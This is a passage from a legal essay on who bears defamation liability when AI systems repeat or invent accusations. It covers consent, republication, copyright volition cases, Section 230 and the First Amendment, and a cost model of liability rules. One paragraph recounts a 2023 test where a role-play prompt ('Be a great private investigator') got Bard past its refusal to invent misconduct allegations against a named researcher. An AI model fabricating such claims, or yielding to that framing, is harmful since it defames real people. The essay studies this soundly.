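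Long (2015), in *The Forgotten Role of Consent in Defamation and Employment Reference Cases*, argues that this comment departs from the rest of tort law, where people consent only to roughly the conduct they expected. A landowner who lets a neighbour dump a few stones has not agreed to large boulders. Read literally, the comment would defeat a claim by a worker who lets a former employer discuss some absences, even if the employer invents a theft.

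The literal reading seems even less reasonable when applied to chatbots. Most people who use one have seen a warning that it makes mistakes. On that reading, anyone who asks about their own name has reason to know that the answer may be defamatory, and so consents to whatever the system makes up. The ordinary tort rule avoids this result because someone who asks "Who is Lee Moran?" expects a biography, perhaps with a wrong date, and not a criminal record.

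If Moran types the question and reads the answer alone, there is no publication, since nobody else has seen it. If a friend or lawyer runs the prompt at Moran's request, someone else has read the answer, but Moran invited the statement. The consent rule still applies when a person asks through someone else. In 1999 the Massachusetts Appeals Court applied it to a job applicant because she had started the chain of inquiry by asking another body to find out why an employer had turned her down.

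Section 584 of the Restatement makes an exception for people who honestly try to find out what someone has been saying about them. In a New York case from 1845, a plaintiff heard that the defendant was accusing him of a crime and had an agent ask about it. The defendant repeated the accusation to the agent, and the plaintiff could sue over the repetition. Moran should be able to rely on the same exception after hearing that a chatbot reports a conviction and asking a friend to check. It would be harder to rely on it for fifty further prompts meant to increase the damages.

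Moran's consent covers only the answers Moran asked for. Test outputs can still be evidence of what strangers probably saw. But a plaintiff is safer relying on a reader who came across the falsehood independently, like the two people who approached Robby Starbuck about output they had received from Google's AI.

### Repetition that the first speaker should expect

Section 576 of the Restatement makes the original accuser liable for harm caused by someone else's repetition if the accuser authorised or intended it, if it was reasonably to be expected, or if the person who repeated it had a privilege to do so. The rule gives Moran another defendant without releasing whoever repeated the claim.

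A customer who posts an accusation in a review on a website that puts an AI summary at the top of each page should expect the summary to include it. The customer is therefore answerable for harm from the summaries in (c) and (d), although it may be less foreseeable that the software would drop the words "one reviewer alleges". The prison sentence in (e) is invented, so it does not repeat anything the customer wrote.

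Someone who types the accusation into a private chat has much less reason to expect strangers to hear it. I doubt it should be enough for the provider to reply that its settings allowed it to reuse the conversation, because few people study those settings, and a court that held users to them would make it risky to ask a chatbot for advice about a dispute with a roofer.

### Who makes a prompted copy?

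Courts have had to decide in copyright cases who acts when a person gives an order to a machine. In *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008), the Second Circuit considered a remote video recorder. Cablevision's customers chose a programme at home, and the company's servers recorded it. Owners of the programmes sued Cablevision for making the copies.

The court looked for volitional conduct, roughly the deliberate act that causes a copy to exist. Cablevision had designed and maintained the system, but the customer had ordered it to record a specific programme. The court held that the customer made the copy, like someone who presses the button on a home video recorder.

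The court also compared a copy shop where staff make copies at a customer's request with one where customers pay to use the photocopier themselves. Cablevision was more like the owner of the second shop, because its system copied programmes automatically on a customer's command, without an employee deciding to operate it. This seems to favour AI providers, since no employee decides to answer a prompt. But Cablevision's recorder returned the programme that the customer had picked. If a customer had ordered a cartoon and received a slightly different one with new dialogue, it would be much harder to say that the customer alone had made it.

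The holding is also too narrow to support the tool argument. The programme owners had given up any claim that Cablevision was liable for helping its customers to infringe, and the court was more comfortable ruling for the company because the law allows such claims. It left open whether a company could contribute so much to a copy that it became directly liable. It also declined to assume that whoever makes a copy also performs the work when the copy is played. If the answer can differ for performance, it can certainly differ for defamation, which is less like copying.

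The Munich court reached a different result for generated text. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025, GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine German songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and received recognisable versions with errors. OpenAI argued that the user alone makes such a copy, and that GEMA had provoked the outputs by trying its prompts several times and setting up custom chatbots described as experts in song lyrics.

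LG München I held that OpenAI, not the user, made the copies, even though the user's prompt triggered them, because OpenAI controlled the copying. OpenAI had selected the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, and the questions did not dictate the content of the answers. German law does treat the user of an online radio recorder as the maker of the recording, much as the Second Circuit treated Cablevision's customers, but the judges held that a language model is not a recording device. They accepted that control might pass to a user who provokes an output. The case is on appeal.

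*GEMA v. Suno*, decided on 31 July 2026, is closer to a case of an AI repeating its users, because the users supplied part of the material. GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in the original lyrics of songs such as "Forever Young", along with the title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". Suno's software returned recordings with melodies recognisably close to the originals. Suno objected that GEMA had made 338 targeted attempts across six songs, that a song's words shape its rhythm and melody, and that typing in original lyrics was not a normal use of the product.

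Munich Regional Court I was not persuaded that the person entering the prompts was responsible for Suno's recordings. GEMA was suing over the music, and its prompts specified no melody, harmony or rhythm. The judges distinguished entering the same prompt again, which does not steer the result, from repeatedly changing the instructions to push the output in one direction. Online tutorials taught people to make cover versions by pasting in lyrics, so Suno could not credibly call the practice unexpected. The court also held that the recordings were Suno's own information and therefore fell outside the EU's protection for hosts. It did not think EU law required it to ask whether Suno had adopted them.

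These judgments give Moran limited help because, in both, the part that broke the law came from the model, which had memorised the lyrics or the tunes. The Grok image suits are similar, since the user supplied a photograph and the model supplied the naked body. When a system accurately echoes a user, the damaging part comes from the user. If GEMA had sued over the lyrics its own staff typed in, Suno would have had a much better defence, and a provider whose system faithfully rewords the accusation against Moran is in the same position. The court's reasoning supports holding the provider responsible for an invented prison sentence, but only weakly supports holding it responsible for the conviction.

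In copyright law, the question is who made the copy, and it does not matter whether the words are true. In a defamation case, however, a provider could prove that the accusation came entirely from the user and still be a republisher.

The Munich court's idea of control still seems useful because it makes responsibility depend on how closely the prompt dictates the result, but it will not always be easy to apply. In a comment accompanying McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman discusses the Perplexity ruling and warns that a provider which does enough for its users may cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the legally relevant actor, leading to inconsistent judgments and high legal costs. When the output is an echo, a court can at least compare it with the prompt.

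### What terms of service can shift

Providers also try to assign responsibility by contract. Suno told the Munich court that its terms "prohibit the use of copyrighted material" and the generation of output that could infringe other people's rights. It described the terms as an effective protective measure, but the court ruled against it.

Terms like these may let the provider close the user's account or demand that the user reimburse any damages the provider has to pay. But the terms, like a disclaimer, cannot waive Moran's rights, because Moran never agreed to them. If they could, a newspaper could escape libel law by having each of its sources sign a form. A right to reimbursement is also worth little when the user is anonymous or has no money, which is when Moran is most likely to sue the provider.

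Moran may have an account with the same chatbot, perhaps to write roofing invoices, and have accepted the same terms. That should not count as consent to a libel, such as the chatbot telling strangers about a conviction that does not exist. Long explains that under the Restatement a broad waiver binds only someone who understood it, and that a general release does not normally cover intentional wrongs. Any ambiguity counts against the party that drafted the document.

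### The posted review

The user in (b) bears the most responsibility because they made the accusation, asked for a review, had the chance to read the draft and then posted it. Letting software choose the words doesn't excuse the user any more than hiring a ghostwriter would.

The provider's part is smaller. It communicated the draft only to the user, who had already made the accusation, and the harm came when other customers read the posted version. But section 576 can also apply to the provider, because its system composed the sentence that the user repeated, and the provider should expect someone who asks for a review to post it.

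Moran would still have to prove that the provider was at fault, which is difficult if the user stated the conviction as a fact and the system only improved the prose. A careful drafting tool might ask whether the user has seen a court record, but it cannot investigate every customer's story. In the United States, Section 230 may also protect the provider for a faithful rewording, though probably not for an added claim that Moran has cheated other customers. If the review contains such an addition, the provider's software wrote the new falsehood, and the user was careless to post it without checking.

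Both the user and the provider could be liable in that case. Under the traditional rule of joint liability, Moran could collect the full damages from either, though only once, and whoever paid might be able to recover a share from the other. Many US states now divide damages according to each defendant's share of the fault. A jury there could put most of the blame for the conviction on the user and most of the blame for the invented victims on the provider.

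The user's instructions could change that division. Suppose the first draft says only that Moran "let me down". The user asks for something stronger, rejects the next version as too mild, and finally tells the system to mention other victims. This is close to the deliberate steering the Munich court described, so the user is mainly responsible for the invented victims. If the user had asked only for "a review of my roofer" and the system had added the victims unprompted, the user could fairly say that the claim about them was not theirs until they posted it.

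## Claiming output as protected speech while denying authorship

xAI says that Minnesota's ban on AI-generated nude images violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech from US governments. In the lawsuits over Grok's pictures, it may also want to say that users provided them, so that Section 230 applies. A home-repairs website could end up in the same position. If a state regulated the wording of AI summaries, the website could object that the wording was its own expression. If Moran then sued over a summary, the website could reply that a reviewer had provided the information. Several federal judges think that a company should not have it both ways.

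### From Moody to Anderson

Their argument starts from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove, rank or label users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, but it also explained how the First Amendment applies to a platform's main feed. A company that compiles other people's posts into a feed creates its own expressive product, as a newspaper editor does by choosing what to print, and the First Amendment protects it even if it accepts nearly every post. The Court had earlier ruled that the organisers of a Boston parade could refuse a message they disliked, even though they were lenient about who could march.

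The majority did not decide whether the same is true of software that responds only to how users behave. In a separate opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, Justice Amy Coney Barrett was unsure whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and the model determines which posts are hateful.

Eight weeks after the platforms won in *Moody*, the Third Circuit relied on that decision to rule against TikTok in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024). TikTok's software had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, who died after imitating it. Her mother sued, and the trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. Judge Patty Shwartz, writing for the appeals court, revived it. She reasoned that Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided. Under *Moody*, a curated feed is the platform's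 own speech for First Amendment purposes, and "it follows" that it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230. Because the mother was suing over TikTok's recommendation, the statute did not bar her claim.

Shwartz also quoted Justice Thomas's complaint that platforms accept full responsibility for their websites when this brings constitutional protection, but disclaim responsibility when it could make them liable. Crowell describes the resulting theory as a trade-off in which content that belongs more to the platform gets less protection from Section 230 and more from the First Amendment.

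### The editor and the letter

The second step of the argument is weak, even though the trade-off sounds fair. The First Amendment protects a newspaper editor's choice to print a reader's letter, but the reader is still the letter's author. Calvert (2026) makes this point about feeds in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, arguing that a right to arrange other people's posts does not make any one of them the platform's own speech for the purposes of a statute.

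A defendant can rely on the First Amendment without claiming the words at issue as its own. The bookseller in *Smith v. California* relied on it although he had not written the book. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which created the actual malice rule, the newspaper won a case about an advertisement that civil rights campaigners had paid it to print.

The history of Section 230 also supports the reply. Congress passed the statute because a court had made Prodigy liable as a publisher for choosing which posts to keep. If choosing posts made them the platform's own information, the statute would mainly protect services that don't choose posts. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, says the statute would then shrink to an immunity for file-hosting services such as Dropbox.

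One can think TikTok should have lost without accepting the argument from *Moody*, as McBrien (2024) does in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, written for EPIC, a digital privacy group. Judge Paul Matey, who agreed with part of the result in *Anderson*, relied on the statute's wording and the older common law. He would shield TikTok from liability for hosting the videos, but not for knowingly distributing them and recommending them to particular children.

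The comparison with a letters page leaves out the message that a recommendation itself carries, roughly "you will like this". Nylah's mother was suing over the harm that message did. Moran's complaint is about the accusation in the review, because a customer who reads about a fraud conviction reacts to that, whatever made the website display it. So the reply to *Anderson* should work better for a website that only features the review of Moran than it did for TikTok. It works less well once software has rewritten the review, because the website can no longer say that the reviewer wrote all of it.

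### How other judges have received Anderson

The fullest response came in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). Two Rohingya women sued Meta for at least $150 billion, alleging that Facebook's software had promoted hateful posts in Myanmar because they attracted the most reactions, and that the posts led to attacks on their villages. The women relied on *Moody* to argue that the software's choices were Meta's own message. Judge Ryan Nelson, writing for the court, accepted that Section 230 might not apply if that were true. But the same court had held in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) that recommendations are tools for communicating other people's content, and the three judges had to follow that decision, so they ruled for Meta.

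All three judges then wrote or joined separate opinions saying that the precedent was wrong. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, thought *Anderson* was right and that every recommendation is a message from the platform. Nelson was sympathetic too, but wanted to wait for a case about software that tailors its choices to each user. Nelson also acknowledged the gap in the *Anderson* argument, conceding that whether curation is speech under the First Amendment "is distinct from" whether it is the platform's own content under Section 230, and that neither the Ninth Circuit nor the Supreme Court had reconciled the two.

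Goldman considers the separate opinions gratuitous because the trial judge had dismissed the case as filed too late and never mentioned Section 230. The women asked for a rehearing by a larger panel. Meta opposed it, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. On 3 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit still followed *Dyroff* in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026). The plaintiff said that Instagram's software had connected sex traffickers with vulnerable people, and the judges answered in a footnote that *Moody* had not overruled *Dyroff*. Their decision is not binding precedent, but it suggests that *Anderson* has not yet changed the law in California, where many AI companies are based.

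Even where *Anderson* applies, it may not cover every case in which a system repeats what a user said. TikTok had conceded that its software, as the complaint described it, was indistinguishable from the software in *Moody*. The Third Circuit also stressed that Nylah had not searched for the video. If she had, TikTok might have looked more like a store of other people's content, and the court did not decide that question. In variant (c), a summary that tells every visitor "one reviewer alleges fraud" is closer to TikTok's unprompted recommendation. In (f), the system was responding to a stranger's specific question, "Is Moran a fraudster?" But the system wrote the "Yes" itself, whereas a search returns a video that somebody else made. The provider would therefore need more than the *Anderson* footnote about searches to claim that someone else supplied the answer.

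### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A provider can also claim First Amendment protection without claiming to be the speaker. Character Technologies did this after Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had become attached to chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI, that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. Among other claims, Garcia alleged that the company had designed the app negligently.

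The company asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. In its motion, quoted in O'Shea's *Artificial Intelligence, Free Speech, and Corporate Constitutional Rights*, it argued that the court did not need to decide "who should be deemed the speaker", because the public has a right to receive information and ideas. It also argued that damages would restrict what millions of other users could read. In a later brief, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the company said that listeners have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source".

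Garcia replied that a listener's right depends on a human speaker, and that nobody in the case claimed to be one, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. In a brief supporting her, three advocacy groups argued that a model's output cannot be speech because it lacks human intent.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she would not assume that the chatbot's messages were speech. Courthouse News quotes her finding that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the app with video games and other protected media without showing how it was similar. She drew on Barrett's doubt about whether a human makes the choice when a language model does the work. According to O'Shea, she also rejected the idea that the chatbot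 itself had rights, citing a 1983 case about a talking cat called Blackie.

Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to call chatbot output speech "at this stage", so the company could try again with evidence. Reports that she ruled the output unprotected overstate her decision. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, also found the company's position odd because, if it was not claiming to be the publisher, its role under the First Amendment was unclear.

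The company sought an early appeal, with support from the free-speech group FIRE. But in January 2026 it and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen it. No court later decided in that case whether the messages were speech.

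### Whose rights could protect the output?

Scholars already disagreed before *Garcia* about whether AI output is protected speech. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) lean toward protecting it. They argue that a company may be speaking through the model it built and, more importantly, that users have a right to read what a model produces and to use it to express themselves.

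Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that nobody with constitutional rights communicates anything when a chatbot answers a question. In his view, the developer has neither thought of the answer nor endorsed it, and the user is no more its speaker than someone who asks a friend a question is the speaker of the friend's reply. The Munich court that ruled on AI Overviews similarly remarked that a generated opinion is nobody's conviction. Salib would still give output some protection, because people use models as tools for speaking and listening, but less than a newspaper article gets.

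Later work has mostly responded to Conway. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls her doubt unfortunate, since chatbots communicate with people in words. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) emphasises how widely people use AI to communicate and find information. In *Libel by Chatbot?*, Browning (2026) asks whether actual malice has any meaning when a machine produced the statement.

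Most of this debate is about text that a model composes in reply to a question. An echo is different because a person expressed the original thought. Whoever posted the review of Moran meant to accuse a roofer of fraud, and the summary in (c) passes that accusation on to the customers it was written for. The argument that no human intended anything therefore fails for an accurate echo, even if it succeeds for replies that a chatbot composes. It is even harder to apply to (b), where the user posts the reworded review as their own.

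The prison sentence in (e), which no human meant, fits Salib's argument much better. Customers might still have an interest in reading the summary, but that interest is weak when the detail is false.

If the provider relies on its own right as the model's creator, it is saying that the summary expresses something of its own, which makes it awkward to argue under Section 230 that the reviewer provided it. If it relies instead on the reviewer's right to speak and the customers' right to read, it can consistently say that the accusation belongs to the reviewer and that readers are entitled to see it. Character Technologies' approach would therefore have suited a review site better than it suited the company, because a review site can name a human speaker.

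The constitutional argument matters less in Moran's case than in Garcia's. O'Shea calls the speech question "make or break" for Garcia, but newspapers have full First Amendment protection and still pay damages for libel when they are at fault. Classifying the summary as speech would therefore not protect a careless provider, but if it were not speech, a state might be free to hold even a careful provider liable without fault.

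### Does "speaker" have to mean the same person?

The First Amendment limits what governments may do to people who write, select, sell or read speech, so several people can have rights in the same sentence. Section 230 protection depends on who provided a piece of information, and the statute's definition also allows for more than one provider. There is no reason to expect the two laws to identify the same people, so the court in *Anderson* needed more support than "it follows" to draw a conclusion about Section 230 from First Amendment law.

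But a provider should not be able to describe the same choice in two incompatible ways. If a state required AI summaries to keep attributions such as "one reviewer alleges", the home-repairs website might challenge the law by arguing that omitting them is an editorial decision. If Moran sued over "Moran has a fraud conviction", the website could still say that the reviewer had supplied the claim about a conviction, but it could not sensibly say that the reviewer had also decided to present the claim as established fact.

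## What each attribution rule rewards developers for building

A company that expects to pay for its system's false accusations can try to make the system more accurate, but it is usually easier to stop the system from answering questions about people. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) urges courts and policymakers to consider which designs their rules encourage. A single example, worked through under five different rules, shows how much the choice of rule can matter.

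### Five rules and three safeguards

Suppose one company builds a model and also offers it to the public, so it is both developer and provider. Its chatbot and its review summaries sometimes repeat false accusations like the one against Lee Moran, and some of these people lose work as a result. All the figures are hypothetical. With no safeguard, the outputs cause $2.0 million of harm a year. The company can add one of three safeguards:

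- **A, checking.** The system compares damaging claims with its sources and keeps attributions such as "one reviewer alleges". This costs $0.4 million and leaves $0.8 million of harm.
- **B, refusing.** The system declines to discuss named people. This costs $0.05 million and leaves $0.1 million of harm, but users lose answers worth $3.0 million to them. The company bears $0.45 million of that loss, for example through cancelled subscriptions.
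- **C, quoting.** The system copies its sources word for word instead of paraphrasing them. This costs $0.1 million and leaves $1.8 million of harm, because an exact quotation of a false review is still false.

Checking has the lowest total cost to society, at $1.2 million ($0.4 million for the safeguard and $0.8 million of remaining harm). The total is $1.9 million for quoting, $2.0 million for doing nothing and $3.15 million for refusing. But the company compares only the costs it bears itself, and those depend on the rule:

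- Full publisher liability makes the company pay for all the harm, however careful it was. This is stricter than current US law, which usually requires fault.
- Negligence makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Assume that checking meets that duty, that refusing does too because it leaves even less harm, and that quoting does not.
- Liability after notice makes it pay only for harm that follows a complaint, which is assumed to be 10% of the total.
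- Immunity for verbatim quotation frees it from paying for exact quotations, but it pays for all other harm.
- User-only liability means that it pays no damages at all.

The table shows the company's own yearly cost under each rule, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | No safeguard | A: checking | B: refusing | C: quoting | Company's choice | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publisher liability | 2.00 | 1.20 | **0.60** | 1.90 | B | 3.15 |
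| Negligence | 2.00 | **0.40** | 0.50 | 1.90 | A | 1.20 |
| Liability after notice | **0.20** | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.28 | Nothing | 2.00 |
| Immunity for verbatim quotation only | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.60 | **0.10** | C | 1.90 |
| User-only liability | **0** | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Nothing | 2.00 |

Under full publisher liability, checking costs the company twice as much as refusing, because it still pays for the $0.8 million of harm that checking misses. Under negligence, if the company checks, it pays no damages, so checking becomes its cheapest option.

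Full liability, the strictest rule, has the worst total, $1.15 million worse than no liability. But it is best for the people whom the system would otherwise accuse. They suffer only $0.1 million of harm, for which the company compensates them, whereas under negligence they bear $0.8 million themselves. Someone who cares more about them than about users who lose answers could reasonably prefer this rule. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* describes a related argument by Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones that attributing output to the tool, the user or the developer serves different values, and that lawmakers should decide which values to advance before they regulate.

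### Which assumptions drive the result

Under full publisher liability, the company's choice depends on how much of the users' loss it bears. In the example it bears 15% and refuses, but if it bore more than 35%, or $1.05 million, it would check instead. A company that sells background research on people might well lose that much business. Refusing could also be the best choice for society if the lost answers were worth less than $1.05 million to users, as they might be for an assistant that mainly writes invoices.

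Cheaper checking would not change that choice, because even with free checks the company would pay for $0.8 million of remaining harm, more than the $0.60 million that refusing costs. The checks would have to be much more accurate, leaving less than $0.2 million of harm at the assumed price of $0.4 million.

Negligence works well in the example because the court chooses the right standard of care. If the court instead accepted quoting as reasonable care, the company would quote, at a cost of $0.1 million. If it accepted a warning label, the company would print the label and do nothing else. Henderson and colleagues expect some companies to invest in boilerplate warnings rather than accuracy. Companies have some reason to do so, because OpenAI's warnings helped it in *Walters*.

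The example also leaves out legal costs. A company that checks will still face lawsuits over the remaining harm and will have to show that it was careful. If its legal costs were over $0.1 million higher than those of a company that refuses, refusing would again be cheaper. However, many victims will never sue because they won't learn of the output. Under a negligence rule, checking is worth its cost only if the company would otherwise expect to pay for more than a fifth of the harm.

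Under liability after notice, making it easier for victims to complain would not lead the company to start checking, because checking is never its cheapest option. The company does nothing until more than about 26% of the harm follows notice, and then it refuses. The example omits the response that notice rules mainly aim for, which is to block the particular claim in the complaint, as Volokh proposes. Blocking the claim might be cheap, but it would prevent at most $0.2 million of harm, because the other $1.8 million comes before anyone complains.

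The result for user-only liability assumes that users do not become more careful. If users expected to pay damages for false accusations, some would check their facts first, and the harm would fall without any effort by the company.

### Why silence is cheap for an intermediary

Felix Wu's *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (2011) explains why a company might bear so little of the loss when it suppresses its users' speech. Collateral censorship occurs when an intermediary suppresses other people's lawful speech to avoid liability for it. Liability also leads speakers to censor themselves, but Wu worries that an intermediary will suppress more than the speakers would.

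People post reviews to build a reputation, take revenge on a business, warn others or express themselves. A website gets none of these benefits. It may earn advertising revenue from reviews, but deleting one review hardly affects that revenue. It also faces more legal risk than the reviewer, because the reviewer knows first-hand what happened, while the website has to judge many posts quickly. The reviewer could promise to cover the website's losses, but only a reviewer with money can keep that promise. Wu therefore expects that a financial message board liable for its users' posts would exclude allegations of corporate wrongdoing, including true ones from whistleblowers.

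Wu shares the *Zeran* court's doubts about liability after notice and cites a study of copyright notices in which more than 30% raised substantive legal questions about the underlying claim.

Wu argues that not everyone who passes on a claim should have immunity. A person who repeats a rumour on a blog has the same interests as an original speaker, so they should face the same liability. Wu criticises courts for asking who "made up" the content instead of who is speaking it.

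Whether a court asks who is speaking or who has a speaker's interests can matter for generated text, though it makes little difference for a blogger. In variant (d), the summary "Moran has a fraud conviction" is in the provider's own voice, but the provider has no more interest in that accusation than a message board has in one of its posts. A court may have good reasons to treat the provider as the author, but the provider would still lack an author's reasons to defend the sentence and might prefer to say nothing about roofers.

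Wu argues that immunity is also unnecessary when the liability is specific to the intermediary and would make no sense for the original speaker, as when an internet provider promises to scan a customer's email for viruses and fails to do it. A duty to keep the words "one reviewer alleges" would be similar, since only someone who passes on the review can drop them. A provider could comply without removing the accusation or deciding whether it is true, so this duty should cause much less collateral censorship than liability for the accusation itself.

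### What the economic models add

In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2024) ask when a platform should pay for harm that others cause through it. In their model, both safe and harmful firms want to reach a platform's users. The platform charges firms for each interaction and can spend money to detect and block the harmful ones.

If harmful firms can pay for all the damage they do, the prospect of paying keeps them away, and the platform doesn't need to be liable. This is the best argument for holding only users liable, but it fails when the wrongdoer is anonymous or has no money, which is true of many reviewers. Holding the platform liable may then help by leading it to raise its price, which drives away harmful firms if they value access less than safe firms do. If they value access more, liability gives the platform a reason to look for them.

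But the best level of liability may be less than the full harm. Suppose showing a fraudulent advertisement causes $10 of expected harm and is worth $7 to the fraudster, who cannot pay damages. The platform charges $4, the most an honest advertiser would pay. If the platform is liable for the full $10, it saves $6 by blocking the advertisement, while society gains only $3. The platform will therefore spend too much on detection, because it ignores the $3 the fraudster keeps after paying for the advertisement. If the platform had to pay only $7 in damages, it would save $3 by blocking the advertisement, the same amount society gains.

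Many people would object to counting a fraudster's profit as a benefit to society, but the objection is weaker for an AI system that repeats its users, because much of what the company ignores is the value of true warnings to honest people. In Hua and Spier's basic model, auditing blocks only harmful firms, and they consider mistaken blocking in an extension. A system that refuses to discuss anyone by name withholds true claims as well as false ones, so too much caution is probably a greater danger than in the basic model.

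Platforms where users choose each transaction are also a separate case in the model. Shoppers pay less for products they expect to be dangerous, so a retail platform already has some reason to keep those products out. If shoppers can see the platform's efforts and bear all the harm themselves, liability is unnecessary and may even make things worse. Spier and Van Loo (2025) also analyse a platform's incentives to protect bystanders separately from its incentives to protect participants. Moran may never have used the chatbot, and its users lose little when it harms a stranger's business. The argument for holding a provider liable is therefore stronger when its system defames someone like Moran than when it misleads the person who chose to use it.

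Hay and Spier, in an older paper that Hua and Spier summarise, consider a case close to variant (b), in which a user posts a review that the system has reworded. They ask whether a manufacturer should pay when a customer uses its product to hurt someone else. If customers cannot pay, extending liability to the manufacturer can lead buyers and sellers to take account of the harm.

Liability can also affect competition. Hua and Spier describe a model by Jeon, Lefouili and Madio in which copyright owners sell on the same platform as firms that infringe their rights, and the platform is liable if it is negligent. Removing the infringing products encourages the owners to innovate but reduces competition, so consumers can end up worse off. Similarly, honest roofers gain when a review site removes false accusations, but if the site also removes true ones, bad roofers face less pressure to improve.

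One weakness of negligence is that a company that checks carefully can add users without paying for the extra harm. The worked example doesn't show this because it fixes the number of users. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) compares strict liability with negligence when more participation increases both a platform's revenue and the harm. In the worked example, a careful company pays nothing for the remaining $0.8 million in harm. If its audience and that harm both doubled, it would still pay no damages. Full liability would at least make it count that harm before expanding.

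### Quotation and the penalty for intervening

A rule that gives immunity only for verbatim quotation would reward companies for building systems that quote, and Henderson and colleagues think existing US law already pushes companies that way. They distinguish extractive systems, which copy passages from sources, from abstractive ones, which paraphrase. Extractive systems resemble the search previews that courts have protected under Section 230. A system that retrieves sources and then paraphrases them is harder to classify, because it can add claims that aren't in any of the sources.

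An exact quotation can reverse its source's meaning. When someone asked Google what to do if a person was having a seizure, its search engine copied a medical website's list of things *not* to do. Henderson and colleagues think that courts might refuse to protect such an extract. The same could happen to Moran if a reviewer wrote, "I heard that Moran has a fraud conviction, but it was another roofer", and the system quoted only "Moran has a fraud conviction". A rule that protected every exact quotation would protect that one too.

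Copyright law gives developers a reason to build systems that quote less, because copying more from a particular source weakens the argument that the copying is fair use. Quoting more could therefore reduce a developer's risk from defamation suits but increase its risk from copyright suits.

Henderson and colleagues also describe a conundrum about human feedback. Developers train models partly on examples and ratings from people. If the ratings come from ordinary users, the developer can argue that third parties provided the information. If the developer pays trained staff to write better answers, the model will probably be safer, but the developer looks more like a publisher. Its records of the falsehoods it tried to correct may also help a plaintiff prove that it knew about them. A developer that avoids looking at its model's outputs may therefore be safer in court than one that tries to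 improve them.

If liability is broad, some developers will probably build systems that say only positive things about people, or nothing at all. Making a model sound positive is easier than making it accurate. By 2023, several programs could classify a text's tone correctly more than 97% of the time on a popular test, while automated fact-checking still had mixed results. But a system that says only positive things might withhold true information about a sexual predator.

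Refusal does not prevent all the harm either. In 2023, Google's Bard declined to answer when asked what Peter Henderson, one of the three authors, was accused of. But when the prompt began with "Be a great private investigator", it invented detailed allegations of academic misconduct against him. Models have changed a great deal since then, but the test shows why the worked example leaves some harm even when the system refuses.

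### Does softening an accusation make the provider its author?

In *Stratton Oakmont*, a court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it tried to keep offensive posts off its boards. A provider might fear similar treatment if it trains its model to make users' claims less harmful. For example, if a reviewer writes that Moran has a fraud conviction, the model could soften the claim to "one reviewer alleges fraud", correct it by adding that court records show no conviction, or leave it out.

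Softening a review's wording should not increase the provider's liability under the republication rule, which applies with or without the change. It also should not increase liability under Section 230 if protection depends on the review's meaning. But if a court treated any new wording as the provider's own creation, as one reading of *Bouck* would, the provider could be liable for the milder paraphrase even though it would have been immune had it quoted the harsher original.

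The worked example shows the cost of that mistake in dollars. If the law protects only verbatim quotation, a company that switches from quoting to checking prevents $1.0 million of harm but raises its own costs by $1.1 million. The comparison with *Stratton Oakmont* is fair for a rule of this kind, but not for negligence, where the same edit is evidence of care.

If the software adds that court records show no conviction, the provider is clearly the author of that addition. The provider risks little if the addition is true, because it helps Moran. But if the software searched for the wrong Moran, it might tell customers that an honest reviewer was wrong, and they might hire a roofer who does have a conviction.

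Subsection (c)(2) of Section 230 separately protects services that in good faith remove material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". This could cover a system that leaves the accusation out. Henderson and colleagues would read the provision broadly, so that a developer never faces greater liability because it tried to remove false speech. They admit that courts may not extend it to a model whose messages the company wrote itself. It also seems more useful against a reviewer who complains about a deletion than against Moran, who would be suing over what the system left in.

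The problem is harder when the software detects a doubtful claim but shows it anyway. Suppose an internal check marks the conviction as unsupported, but the software includes it in the summary because the reviewer seems sincere. Moran's lawyer would use that mark as evidence that the company had reason to doubt the claim. A company without a checker would have no such record, which gives developers an incentive to avoid checking. Courts could reduce that incentive by treating the absence of a checker as possible evidence of carelessness.

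Even on an unfavourable reading, a provider today would be better off than Prodigy, which was exposed to liability for posts it had never touched because it moderated others. Under a claim-by-claim comparison of the output with the user's text, the provider would be liable only for what its software changed, unless the change made the original accusation more damaging or presented it as the provider's own.

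### Where the bills in Congress fit

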